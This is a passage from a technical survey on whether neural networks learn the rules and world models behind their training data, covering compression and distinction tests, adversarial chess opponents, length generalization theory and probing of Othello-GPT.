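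The theorem implies that, for any two states of the smallest automaton, some continuation is allowed from one and forbidden from the other. (The characterization set in the W-method consists of such continuations.) Vafa and colleagues collect the shortest ones. Write $A(q)$ for the set of continuations that break no rule from state $q$. The Myhill–Nerode boundary between states $q_1$ and $q_2$ is the set of all $z$ such that

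$$z \in A(q_1), \quad z \notin A(q_2),$$

and every shorter beginning of $z$ is allowed from both states.

Suppose one Connect-4 board has 990 discs in column 3, another has 998, and the other columns are empty. All 49 sequences of two moves are legal on both boards. The shortest sequence that distinguishes them is 333, because two more discs fill column 3 on the second board and the third is illegal. The boundary also contains longer sequences such as 1333, which starts with a move in another column. A test that checks only the next move can't detect the difference between these boards.

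### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues derive two tests from the theorem. The compression test uses two different sequences that lead to the same state. The rules allow the same continuations after both, so the network should too. The researchers sample continuations that the network allows after one sequence and check whether it also allows them after the other. A single disagreement counts as a failure.

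The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states. The true boundary between them consists of continuations that the rules allow after the first sequence but not after the second. Recall is the share of this boundary that the network also allows after the first sequence but not after the second. Precision is the share of the continuations the network allows only after the first sequence that the rules also allow only after the first.

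The board-ignoring program scores perfectly on compression because it allows every continuation after every sequence, but its distinction recall is zero. A network that treated every sequence as a separate case could have high distinction recall but score poorly on compression. Both tests need a threshold for deciding which continuations the network allows. Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as allowed if the network gave each of its symbols a probability above 0.01.

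### Taxi rides in Manhattan

To apply the tests, Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan in early 2014 and wrote a route for each as text. A route consists of the origin, the destination, a series of compass directions such as N or SW, and an end symbol. The map has 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street. Each state pairs the current intersection with the destination, so there are about 21 million states.

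They built three training sets: 2.9 million shortest paths; 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, computed after randomly lengthening some streets to imitate traffic; and 91 million random walks, which took legal turns at random. For each set, they trained transformers with 89.3 million and 1.5 billion weights from scratch and analysed the better one. This was the smaller network for shortest paths and the larger one for the other two sets.

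The networks produced valid routes for 96% to 99% of new origin-destination pairs. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time. All three networks scored nearly 100% on the legal-next-move test, but their results on the new tests were very different.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
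| Shortest paths | Nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Low recall is partly what we should expect from a network that has learned shortest paths well. Its training data contain no roundabout turns, so it gives them little probability even when they are legal, like the legal chess moves that experts never play. That doesn't excuse its compression score, though. Two shortest routes that meet on the way to the same destination should normally finish in the same way. (The test also used routes that weren't shortest paths, but only if the network gave every turn on them a probability above the threshold.)

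Failure on the compression test is even harder to excuse for the network trained on random walks. Vafa and colleagues compared routes of equal length. If two random walks of equal length reach the same intersection and have the same destination, they have the same probability of continuing in each direction. A network that predicted these walks perfectly would therefore pass the test at any threshold. The trained network scored 100% when the continuations were one turn long, but only 50% with complete continuations.

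That 50% depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.0001, the same network scored 0.79 on compression, 1.00 on distinction precision and 0.97 on recall. At 0.1, its compression fell to 0.16, and at 0.000001, compression rose to 0.99 but recall fell to 0.11. Vafa and colleagues conclude that no threshold makes any of the networks coherent. That is right if coherence means a perfect score, but at 0.0001 the random-walk network comes much closer to the true map than the main result suggests.

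### An impossible map

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that the random-walk network seemed to be using. They had the network generate 6,400 routes and traced them from intersection to intersection, adding real streets wherever they could. When a route took a turn that doesn't exist, their program invented a street, choosing the one that let it follow the route for longest. Many of the invented streets pointed in impossible directions or passed over other streets. The researchers then added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, and the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. So the network was not just using the right map and making random errors.

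The drawing is an illustration, not a measurement. It assumes the network uses one fixed map, which may be false, and a different program would draw different nonexistent streets. The routes used to draw it also connected randomly chosen intersections, and only about 80% of them were valid, compared with more than 95% for trips like those in training. However, maps drawn from more typical trips also contained impossible streets.

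The consequences were clearest in tests with detours. At each step, with some fixed probability, the network's choice was replaced with a random legal turn from which the destination could still be reached.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
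| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The table gives the share of valid routes. The shortest paths in training averaged about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of routes would include at least one. The success rate of the shortest-path network fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that almost any detour made it fail, whereas a driver who knew the streets would find another way.

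### Othello and seating puzzles

In the board game Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and turn over any opposing discs they trap. Vafa and colleagues tested two networks that Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained, one on championship games and the other on random legal games. The championship network scored 0.00 on compression, 0.65 on distinction precision and 0.27 on recall. The random-game network scored 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00. When random legal moves replaced 10% of the networks' choices, the championship network completed 5% of its games without an illegal move, while the random-game network completed 97%.

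The Othello result matters because it shows that the tests can be passed. A transformer trained only to predict moves scored nearly perfectly in a game with a very large number of positions.

Vafa and colleagues also gave seating puzzles to eight large language models, including GPT-4. Three people sit in three seats, and the model reads statements about where they sit. The state is the set of arrangements that are still possible. For example, "A is in seat 1" and "B is in seat 2" lead to the same state as "B is in seat 2" and "C is in seat 3". Any further statement, such as "A is two seats away from C", is therefore acceptable after both pairs or after neither.

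When the statements determined the whole arrangement, the models answered between 77% and 100% of questions correctly, and GPT-4 got all of them right. But their compression scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.53, and their distinction recall from 0.18 to 0.57. GPT-4 scored 0.21 and 0.56. (The paper's text says that no model exceeded 40% on compression, but its table gives 0.53 for the largest Qwen model.)

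These models are old. The scores also exaggerate how often they contradicted themselves, because a model failed on a state if it contradicted itself on even one of five further statements. If the contradictions were independent, GPT-4's score of 0.21 would mean that it contradicted itself on about 27% of the statements, which is still surprisingly often for a model that solved every complete puzzle.

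### An opponent that provokes illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity avoid the threshold by testing only the move that a network plays. Their program plays White against the network. On each turn, it checks every legal move and plays the one after which the network would give the most probability to illegal replies. The program wins as soon as the network ranks an illegal reply first or wrongly predicts that the game is over, and one win is enough to disprove soundness.

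The study trained 24 networks with 86 million weights each, using six collections of games and four training methods. The standard method trained the network to predict the next symbol in the game. Another trained it to give equal probability to every piece that can move, and then to every square the chosen piece can reach. This shows the network that every other move is illegal, which ordinary games don't. The remaining two methods also trained the network to report the position of the pieces, which made little difference to soundness.

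No network was sound. The table gives results for the version of the program that sums the probabilities of all illegal replies, starting from 1,000 openings from each network's training games.

| Training games | Next symbol: legal moves in ordinary games | Next symbol: successful attacks | All legal moves: legal moves in ordinary games | All legal moves: successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
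| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 100% | 95.39% | 100% |
| 2 million random | 99.14% | 99.9% | 98.62% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 99.4% | 99.85% | 96.7% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.40% | 100% | 96.71% | 100% |
| 8 million by the chess engine Stockfish | 99.77% | 64.4% | 99.91% | 98.5% |
| 16 million human games from Lichess | 99.85% | 48.1% | 99.98% | 95.1% |

The Lichess network trained on all legal moves made the fewest illegal moves in ordinary games, but nearly all attacks on it succeeded. One reason is that it wasn't trained to play well, so its games lasted much longer. Against an opponent that moved at random, they averaged about 130 moves, compared with 50 for the Lichess network trained on the next symbol. Many networks of this kind failed only after the game had become longer than any in their training data.

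The network that looks safest in the table is also less sound than the table suggests. Against an earlier version of the attacking program, which looked for the single most likely illegal reply, the network failed in just under 39% of games that began with familiar openings. The failure rate rose to 67% when each side first made 10 random legal moves, to 79% with 20 each, and to 86% with 30.

Weaker opponents would have made some networks look much better. Vafa and colleagues had also tried detours that used the legal move to which the network gave the lowest probability, but Balogh and Jelasity found this about as effective as choosing moves at random. The Othello network trained on random games survived nearly all detours of both kinds, but this is only weak evidence that it would survive an opponent that chose moves to make it fail.

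The chess test can't show breadth, because a network can pass by knowing only one legal reply to each position. It also can't prove that a network is sound, because a stronger opponent might find an error that the test's opponent missed. But it doesn't depend on a chosen threshold, and it works for any domain in which a program can check moves, including those that no finite automaton can describe.

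### Random games or expert games?

Networks did much better with random data than with expert data in Vafa and colleagues' tests on taxi routes and Othello. In the chess test, however, networks trained to predict the next symbol did better with expert games. The results probably conflict because the tests measure different things, though the number and length of games also differed.

Suppose a position has 30 legal moves. A network that has learned random games well gives each about 3%, so an illegal move needs only slightly more than that to rank first. A network trained on expert games might give 50% to its top move, and would then never play an illegal move that it gave 4%. Compression and distinction depend on all the moves above the threshold, so they reveal that the expert network has not learned legal moves that nobody plays. Balogh and Jelasity's data support this explanation. When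 they compared the moves that each network gave a probability of at least 0.01 with the legal moves, the two sets matched better for networks trained on random games.

Random data can help larger, pretrained models as well as small networks trained from scratch. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) further trained Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion weights, on planning problems such as building a stack of blocks with a robot arm that moves one block at a time. Some copies learned from efficient plans produced by a planning program, and others from random sequences of valid actions. The random sequences generally led to better recovery of the rules, on both familiar and unfamiliar problems.

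Emami and colleagues think the important factor is how many different states the examples reach. Random actions often undo each other, as when a block is picked up and put back, so they also made random sequences that never returned to an earlier state. They also found that the internal activity of some models separated valid actions from invalid ones well, even though the models' output probabilities separated them poorly. A test on outputs can therefore underestimate what a network has learned.

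### What does the network treat as the same?

The tests so far examine a network after it has finished learning. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead test how it learns something new. They give each state a random label of 0 or 1, train the network a little further on 100 labelled sequences, and see which labels it predicts for other sequences. They do this 100 times, with new random labels each time.

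If a network organizes what it has learned by state, it should give the same label to two sequences that lead to the same state, and often give different labels to two that lead to different states. Vafa and colleagues call these tendencies the inductive bias towards respecting state and the inductive bias towards distinguishing state. They score both so that 0 means the predictions are uninformative and 1 is perfect.

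In the simplest domain, a marker moves left, moves right or stays still on a line with five positions. A transformer always made legal moves there, but scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing state. An LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same two measures. In Othello, a transformer whose top choice was legal 99.9% of the time scored 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on the game did not improve either score.

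That conclusion can't be right in general. Vafa and colleagues also trained both transformers, one pretrained on Othello and one not, to predict which player had more discs on the board. The pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, and the other 75.4%. The pretrained transformer had evidently learned a lot about the board that training on random labels didn't reveal.

Predicting random labels is also a strange task. Someone who knows Othello perfectly, and sees 100 games randomly marked 0 or 1, might guess that the marks depend on the last move or on who is ahead. They could guess wrong without misunderstanding the rules. The test measures what a network treats as similar when it learns something new, which is important if we want to use the network for other tasks, but it is less direct evidence about whether the network knows which moves are legal.

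The most informative result is that the transformer was worse at distinguishing different boards when they had the same legal moves (a score of 0.46) than when their legal moves differed (0.63). All the other kinds of network showed the same pattern. Next-move training seems to push networks toward grouping positions by what can happen next, even when the positions will differ later. A network that did only this would fail in the same way as the Connect-4 program that ignores the board.

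Vafa and colleagues found a similar problem outside formal domains. A transformer trained on simulated solar systems predicted the positions of planets very accurately. After further training to predict gravitational force, its force predictions implied a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

### Would people pass these tests?

None of these studies gave people the compression test, which would require showing them the same text as the network, without a board or a map. Most people who play chess couldn't list the legal moves after hearing 40 random ones read out, because they would lose track of the pieces, but we wouldn't conclude that they don't know the rules. A network may also fail because it loses track of the state, not because it has the rules wrong. Unlike a listener, though, a transformer can look back at every earlier move.

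Some evidence suggests that people do well on a fairer test. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) compared 517 people with five leading reasoning models. Both explored unfamiliar simulated environments and then had to act in altered versions of them. People came close to the best possible scores, while the models often failed. The models' scores depended on the wording of the prompt, but the gap remained large with every wording tested. However, people could restart the environments at any time and didn't have to follow long strings of symbols in their heads, so we can't infer that they would do well on compression.

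The compression test is strict, but its strictness doesn't explain most of the shortest-path network's failures in the taxi study. A pair of routes failed if the network treated even one of 30 sampled continuations differently after the two routes. If such differences were independent, the network could have scored 0.10 by treating only about 7% of continuations differently. But it would then have scored about 0.46 on a test with 10 samples, and Vafa and colleagues got 0.14. Most of the failures therefore involved pairs of routes for which the network treated many continuations differently.

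### More training and newer models

Some of the taxi results reflect too little training. Vafa and colleagues made only one pass through the random walks. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, made six passes through the same data. Their standard transformer scored 0.65 on compression, up from 0.50, and 85% of its routes were valid when detours replaced three quarters of its turns, up from 74%. They also trained a transformer to predict both the next turn and its own next internal state. It scored 0.71 on compression, and 95% of its routes were valid with the same detours. All the networks had nearly perfect scores on legal next turns, so that test could not have shown the improvement.

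Their results also show that compression doesn't always predict how well a network handles detours. A network trained to predict several turns jointly scored only 0.32 on compression but produced valid routes in 87% of cases with detours, slightly more than the standard transformer. The compression test may penalize small differences in probability that don't affect which turn a network predicts.

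We can check whether a model's moves are legal even when its maker doesn't reveal its probabilities. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked several models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, for the best move in 1,500 positions. A third of the positions were common in master games, a third were reached by playing 20 random legal moves, and the rest had the kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares.

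All the models made illegal moves much more often as the positions became less familiar, although the rules are the same in every position. The prompt gave the position, so the models didn't have to keep track of earlier moves. Some errors may come from misreading the compact notation, which replaces runs of empty squares with numbers. The comparison between companies used the lowest reasoning settings, and more reasoning improved the models' play, so we can't infer from these results how often the strongest current models would make illegal moves with more reasoning.

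Complete games can also be misleading because a language model may fail for reasons other than not knowing the rules. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), models played by calling tools, such as one that lists the legal moves, and 54 of the 76 models had games that ended abnormally. Illegal moves made up 37.9% of the errors. The other 62.1% were replies that the program couldn't interpret, which reflect the models' ability to follow a format rather than their knowledge of chess. Some models chose an illegal move even after receiving a list of the legal ones, which is hard to attribute to ignorance of the rules.

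### Worst cases and ordinary use

An opponent that searches for a network's mistakes is very different from the opponents the network would usually face. In another test by Balogh and Jelasity, the opponent played whichever legal move the network gave the highest probability. The Lichess network trained to predict the next symbol failed in 29% of these games, mostly by wrongly predicting the end of the game. It made an illegal move in only 3% of games. About 70% of the Lichess training games stop early, usually because a player resigns, so some of the wrong endings may just imitate resignations, which the rules allow at any time.

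The 3% is the more useful figure for someone who wants a program to play ordinary games. But the rules of chess apply to every position, so a claim that the network knows them has to cover unusual positions too. The attacks used only legal moves, and after 30 random moves by each side they succeeded 86% of the time, which is too often to dismiss as rare exceptions to a rule the network otherwise follows.

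## Does the competence extend beyond the lengths seen in training?

Many of the chess networks that Balogh and Jelasity attacked failed only after a game grew longer than any in their training data. Length is a natural test of whether a network has learned a rule, because the input can grow indefinitely while the rule stays the same. Researchers use the term "length generalization" for success on inputs longer than any seen in training.

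A network can succeed at every length only if its architecture can carry out the rule with some setting of the weights, training finds such a setting, and the trained network keeps working as inputs grow. Errors on long strings are not enough to tell which of these conditions failed.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Finite automata and recurrent networks take one step per symbol, so they take more steps on longer strings. A transformer processes all the symbols at once through a fixed number of layers, and in each layer every position collects information from other positions. A transformer with 12 layers has 12 rounds of computation whether the string has 10 symbols or 10,000.

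A transformer can imitate an automaton on a long string by taking a shortcut, which uses far fewer layers than the string has symbols. For example, an automaton can check whether a binary string has an even number of 1s by switching between two states, even and odd, at each 1. On the string 1011, a transformer's first layer can combine neighbouring symbols: 10 switches the state, and 11 leaves it unchanged. A second layer can combine these results to find that the whole string switches the state from even to odd. Each further layer doubles the length covered, so 10 layers are enough for 1,024 symbols and 20 for about a million. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), Liu and colleagues proved that every finite automaton has a shortcut whose number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the length, and that many automata need only a fixed number. Ordinary training could find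 shortcuts, but they often made errors on strings unlike those in training.

Another shortcut is to count the 1s and look up whether the count is even. A network that has stored the answers for counts up to 40 has no answer for 41. Counting also gets harder with length because a transformer collects information by averaging. One extra 1 changes the average by 0.1 in a string of 10 symbols, but by only 0.001 in a string of 1,000.

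Some rules are probably beyond any transformer with a fixed number of layers. Under certain assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ in a single pass. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, gates that can count their inputs, and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with input length. The even-count language is in TC⁰. Wei points out that finding the truth value of nested formulas, such as "(1 and (not 0)) or 0", is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class that includes TC⁰. If the two classes differ, as is generally assumed, no transformer can evaluate formulas of every depth in a single pass, though one could evaluate all formulas up to some depth.

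### A perfect network that training doesn't find

Training may not lead to a perfect solution even if one exists. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, built an LSTM by hand for the language of strings made of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. One memory cell goes up by 1 for every *a* and down by 1 for every *b*, and the network predicts the end of the string when the cell returns to zero. The network gives the right probabilities for any number of *a*'s.

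They then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the starting weights and the standard methods for preventing overfitting. The best network was trained on strings with at most 21 *a*'s and classified strings with up to 72 correctly. At 73 it began to accept strings with one *b* too few, apparently because its counter had lost part of the count. The researchers had used strings with 22 to 71 *a*'s to decide when to stop training and which network to keep, so the failure just beyond that range is probably not a coincidence.

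The usual training penalty did not favor the perfect, hand-built network over the trained one, since both averaged 0.358 on the training data. Another network, trained without stopping early, got 0.357 but did even worse on long strings. Two common additions to the penalty count against the hand-built network because they discourage large weights, and it uses weights of 127 or more to keep its count exact.

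Lan and colleagues recommend minimizing description length instead. This is the sum $L(H) + L(D \mid H)$ from Freeborn's inequality, with the network as the hypothesis. Horning's learner made the same kind of trade-off when choosing between grammars. Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction and count the bits it needs. A weight of 127 takes about 20 bits, while 0.387 takes about 40 because it has to be written as 387/1000. The hand-built network had a description length of about 3,920, compared with about 5,880 for the best trained one. It also had a shorter description length than all the nearby networks they checked.

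That comparison slightly favours the hand-built network, because the researchers designed it partly to have a short description. They also checked only a two-dimensional slice of the possible weights. *Simplicity-Based Language Modeling Using Artificial Neural Networks* (Lan, 2024) provides stronger evidence. This thesis includes joint work that used simulated evolution to find networks, with description length as the measure of fitness. The search produced small networks for several counting languages and for addition, and they were so simple that the researchers could prove some of them correct for every possible input.

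A network can therefore learn an exact rule from finitely many examples. But description length changes in jumps as the weights change, so ordinary training methods can't minimize it, and the approach has so far worked only on small problems.

### Strings that are almost right

van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *MLRegTest*, trained four kinds of network on labelled strings from 1,800 regular languages. The training strings had 20 to 29 symbols. Some test strings were random, and others came in pairs that differed by a single edit, with only one string of each pair in the language.

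| Test strings | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20–29 symbols, random | 94.4% |
| 31–50 symbols, random | 88.8% |
| 20–29 symbols, one edit apart | 78.1% |
| 31–50 symbols, one edit apart | 73.4% |

Near misses reduced accuracy by about 15 percentage points, while extra length reduced it by only about 5. Length made almost no difference to the best kind of network, a recurrent design called the GRU, which scored 97.6% on short random strings, 96.6% on long ones, and about 85% on near misses of either length. (The published averages for the four kinds of network don't quite match the overall averages in the table, but the pattern is the same.) A network can therefore do well on long strings without having learned the correct rule, if few of those strings are close to the boundary between correct and incorrect.

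The number of states had little to do with how hard a language was. A 16-symbol version of the even-count language needs only two states, but after 1,000 training strings, two of the four networks still performed at chance on the long near misses. The GRU got 99.96% of them right and the transformer 80.92%.

van der Poel and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with experiments on random automata, like those that Valvoda and colleagues ran. When they generated automata at random, about 88% recognized languages that a list of forbidden substrings can define, which is one of the simplest types. The share depends on how one generates the automata, but networks may look better on random rules than on carefully chosen ones.

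Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (*Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, 2024) trained networks directly to accept or reject strings, so they didn't need to choose a threshold for a language model's probabilities. For each of 18 languages, they trained networks on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. The table shows the best accuracy that any of 40 trained networks reached on some of these languages.

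| Language | Transformer | Simple recurrent network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd number of 1s | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 01 repeated any number of times | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| More 1s than 0s | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| A string, a marker and a copy of the string | 86% | 95% | 95% |
| Correct sums in binary | 88% | 92% | 92% |

The recurrent networks usually did better than the transformers. No network was perfect on any non-regular language except "more 1s than 0s". Training the networks to also predict the next symbol, or the set of allowed next symbols, helped only in some cases.

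The 92% for binary sums is weak evidence that the recurrent networks learned to add. Their only mistakes were accepting strings with the right format but the wrong answer, so they may have learned little more than the format.

Butoi and colleagues go too far in presenting these best scores as evidence of what each kind of network can express. A solution may exist even if training fails to find it in 40 attempts. Transformers, for example, can express the odd-count language, so their best score of 60% reflects a failure of learning.

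### Which rules carry over to longer strings?

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, developed a theory of which rules transformers will extend to longer strings. It uses C-RASP, a small programming language whose operations resemble what a transformer's layers do. At each position in a string, a C-RASP program can count the positions so far that meet some condition, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine the results with "and" and "not". To recognize strings with more 1s than 0s, it needs only one comparison:

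$$\#[1] > \#[0].$$

No C-RASP program recognizes the even-count language, because comparing counts isn't enough to determine whether a count of any size is even. Some versions of C-RASP can also use whether a position is odd or even. These versions can recognize even-length strings of *a*'s by checking the position of the last *a*, but this doesn't work when other symbols separate the symbols being counted.

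The main theorem is about an idealized learner much like those in Gold's model. For each $n$, the learner picks a transformer that gives the right output on every input of up to $n/2$ symbols and whose complexity, on a particular measure, is close to the lowest possible for such a transformer. If a suitable C-RASP program exists for the rule, then from some $n$ onwards the chosen transformers are right on every input of up to $n$ symbols. This is because the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms, and each wrong one eventually makes a mistake that rules it out.

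Huang and colleagues tested this prediction on 17 regular languages. They found programs for 13 of them and proved that none exists for the other four. They trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. The transformers succeeded on the 13 languages with programs and failed on the other four. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same pattern for regular languages, using training strings of up to 200 symbols and test strings of up to 500.

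The theory also predicts trouble with copying arbitrary strings and adding numbers of any length. Roughly, a program of this kind can carry only a fixed number of counts from the first half of an input to the second. A count of up to 1,000 takes about 10 bits, but checking that two 1,000-bit halves are identical may require all 1,000 bits of the first half. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) applies the theory to more copying and retrieval tasks and finds, for example, that the theory predicts no difference between retrieving what is to the right of a symbol and what is to its left.

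The original theorem doesn't say how long the training strings have to be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no program can compute a sufficient length in general. If one could, we could decide whether any two C-RASP programs recognize the same language by comparing them on all strings up to that length, but that problem is known to be undecidable. For a restricted version of C-RASP, which matches transformers with limited numerical precision, a sufficient length can be computed, but it grows exponentially with the size of the program.

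Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, used restricted versions like this one to explain a result that seemed to contradict the theory. Suppose that strings must have an even number of 1s and no more than 50 of them. A C-RASP program now exists, so transformers should be able to handle longer strings, but in experiments they can't. The program has to list the allowed counts:

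$$\#[1] = 0 \;\text{ or }\; \#[1] = 2 \;\text{ or }\; \cdots \;\text{ or }\; \#[1] = 50.$$

Its size grows in proportion to the limit. The number of training strings known to be enough grows exponentially with that size. The rule "more than 50 1s" needs only one comparison, and doubling the limit adds only one binary digit to it. Transformers extend that rule to longer strings almost perfectly.

Zetzsche and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers of training strings are upper bounds, so fewer strings might be enough. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it shows another way a length test can mislead. A transformer that had learned only the list of even numbers would be right on strings of any length with up to 50 1s, even though it hadn't learned the general rule.

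The theory's predictions are also less reliable outside its own experiments. A C-RASP program exists for the strings that repeat *ab* (the same language as 01 repeated), but the best of Butoi and colleagues' transformers scored only 86% on it. Those transformers encoded positions differently from Huang and colleagues' transformers, and all of them were trained with a label for each whole string, whereas Huang and colleagues trained theirs on the exact set of symbols allowed at every position. The existence of a program is probably a good guide to what transformers can learn under favourable conditions, but it doesn't guarantee that every training method will succeed.

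### Sums with one more digit

Barman and colleagues tested whether language models can add longer numbers than those they were trained on. They further trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, on 50,000 examples with numbers of up to 20 digits. In one version, a positional aid labelled each digit with its column so the model could tell which digits to add together. In another, they gave the model extra information about each number's value and extra training on features such as carries.

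| Training | Up to 20 digits | 21–22 digits | 23–24 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Positional aid | 92% | 73% | 34% |
| Extra numerical information | 99% | 73% | 10% |

With ordinary text, other models' scores also dropped sharply beyond the lengths seen in training. Lucie-7B, which has about ten times as many weights, was trained on numbers of up to 30 digits. It scored 98.6% within that range, 13.6% on numbers one or two digits longer, and 2.3% on numbers three or four digits longer.

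A failure on long inputs doesn't always mean that the rule is missing. Lan and colleagues' hand-built network would fail if it ran in ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, because a counter that goes up by 1 gets stuck at 16,777,216. More precise numbers would fix this without any change to the procedure, so it makes sense to say that the network has the rule but is limited by memory.

Occasional errors on individual digits don't seem to explain Qwen3-0.6B's sharp drop in accuracy on longer numbers. If the model had a constant chance of getting each digit wrong, its 76% accuracy on shorter numbers would imply that it got more than half of the 21- and 22-digit sums right. A failure to write more than 21 digits, the length of the longest answer in training, can't explain the whole drop either, because about 40% of sums of two 21-digit numbers have only 21 digits.

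A more likely cause is that the model couldn't match up the digits. In "68+57", the 8 and the 7 are three symbols apart. With two $n$-digit numbers, matching digits are $n+1$ symbols apart, so at 21 digits the model had to connect symbols at a distance that had never mattered in its training on sums. The positional aid removes this difficulty but doesn't show the model how to carry. Since it raised accuracy on 21- and 22-digit numbers from 0% to 73%, much of the original drop in accuracy must have come from failing to line up the digits.

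That is only a partial excuse, because lining up the digits is part of adding written numbers. A child who could add only when someone else had arranged the columns would have learned part of the method. Even with the aid, accuracy fell to 34% at 23 and 24 digits, whereas a constant error rate would have kept it above 80%. The model trained on ordinary text seems to have learned a procedure tied to particular lengths, while the model with the aid seems to have learned something more general but still unreliable.

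Barman and colleagues say that their experiments don't fully separate the ability to represent long numbers from the ability to add them. One test would be to pad small numbers to 21 digits with leading zeros. If a model could add 68 and 57 but not the padded versions, its problem would be with the length of the text. Another test would be to use long numbers that never require a carry.

Barman and colleagues trained models to judge whether a universal claim holds for a whole sequence. Training on the verdict after each item, as well as the final answer, let the models handle longer sequences, but their accuracy still collapsed once the sequences grew long enough.

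### Models that write out their steps

A model that reasons in writing makes another pass through its layers for every symbol it writes, so given enough text, it can in principle carry out any computer program. But Wei reports a 2026 theorem by Kraus and colleagues that limits what such a model can learn. Even with written reasoning, an idealized learner can extend a rule to every length only if the rule is in TC⁰, assuming a finite alphabet and standard ways of encoding positions. Writing out the steps helps at a given length only if the model can carry out each step correctly in a text of that length.

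Wei concludes that a transformer can't learn to evaluate nested expressions of every depth, but this follows only for an idealized learner. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that researchers use such models of learning to study whether a sequence of transformers, trained on increasingly long inputs, increasingly large vocabularies, or both, converges on one algorithm. An actual language model is a single network that can read only a limited amount of text. The theorem doesn't establish the length at which such a network will fail, which might be far beyond anything a user needs.

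Help from outside the network also complicates comparisons. Wei cites results on SLOG, a test with sentences nested more deeply than those in training. Transformers scored 40.6% on the parts that required new structures, while systems with some of the grammar built in scored 70.8%. Wei argues that these systems did better because they never had to learn the hardest part. Similarly, a language model that adds long numbers by running a program doesn't carry out the steps itself.

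Panda and colleagues found that large models that reason in writing still lose accuracy as tasks get longer. But outsiders usually don't know how long the longest examples in a commercial model's training data are, so they can't tell whether a task exceeds them. If a model correctly adds two 50-digit numbers, it may have extended a rule learned from shorter sums, or it may have been trained on sums of that length.

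## What does the inside of a network add to the evidence?

Examining a network's weights and internal activity provides more evidence than looking only at its outputs, because a general mechanism looks different from a store of familiar cases. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network contains and interventions to test whether it uses that information.

### Probes and interventions

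Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, its activations, for every position in the input string. To build a probe, an investigator runs the network on many strings, records the activations, and labels each record with a property of the string so far, such as whether it has an even number of 1s. They then train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activations, and test it on new strings. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible label and picks the label with the highest sum.

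A probe can accurately predict a property that the network doesn't compute. Even random weights preserve some information about the input, and a powerful probe can learn to compute the property from that information. The usual control is to train the same probe on an untrained network and measure how much less accurate it is.

The network may also contain information that has no effect on its output. To check, the investigator changes the activations until the probe's reading switches, say from "even" to "odd", and then runs the rest of the network. If the network uses the information, its output should change to match. Any large disturbance will change the output somehow, so this test needs a control too, such as a similar edit that should make no difference.

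### The board inside Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used both methods on Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer they had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. (Vafa and colleagues later found that this network did nearly perfectly on their compression test.) The network saw only lists of squares, such as C5 or F4, yet its top choice was illegal just 0.01% of the time. Memorized games can't explain this, because another copy, trained without any games that opened on C5, had an error rate of 0.02% on sequences it had never seen.

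The probes classified each square as empty, black or white. A linear probe was wrong about 20% of the time at best, not much better than the 27% error rate on an untrained network. A more powerful, two-layer probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with 26% on the untrained network.

Li and colleagues then edited the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They compared the network's new top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each missing legal move and each illegal one as an error. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06, against 2.59. An edit that merely disrupted the network could hardly have produced the right moves for such boards.

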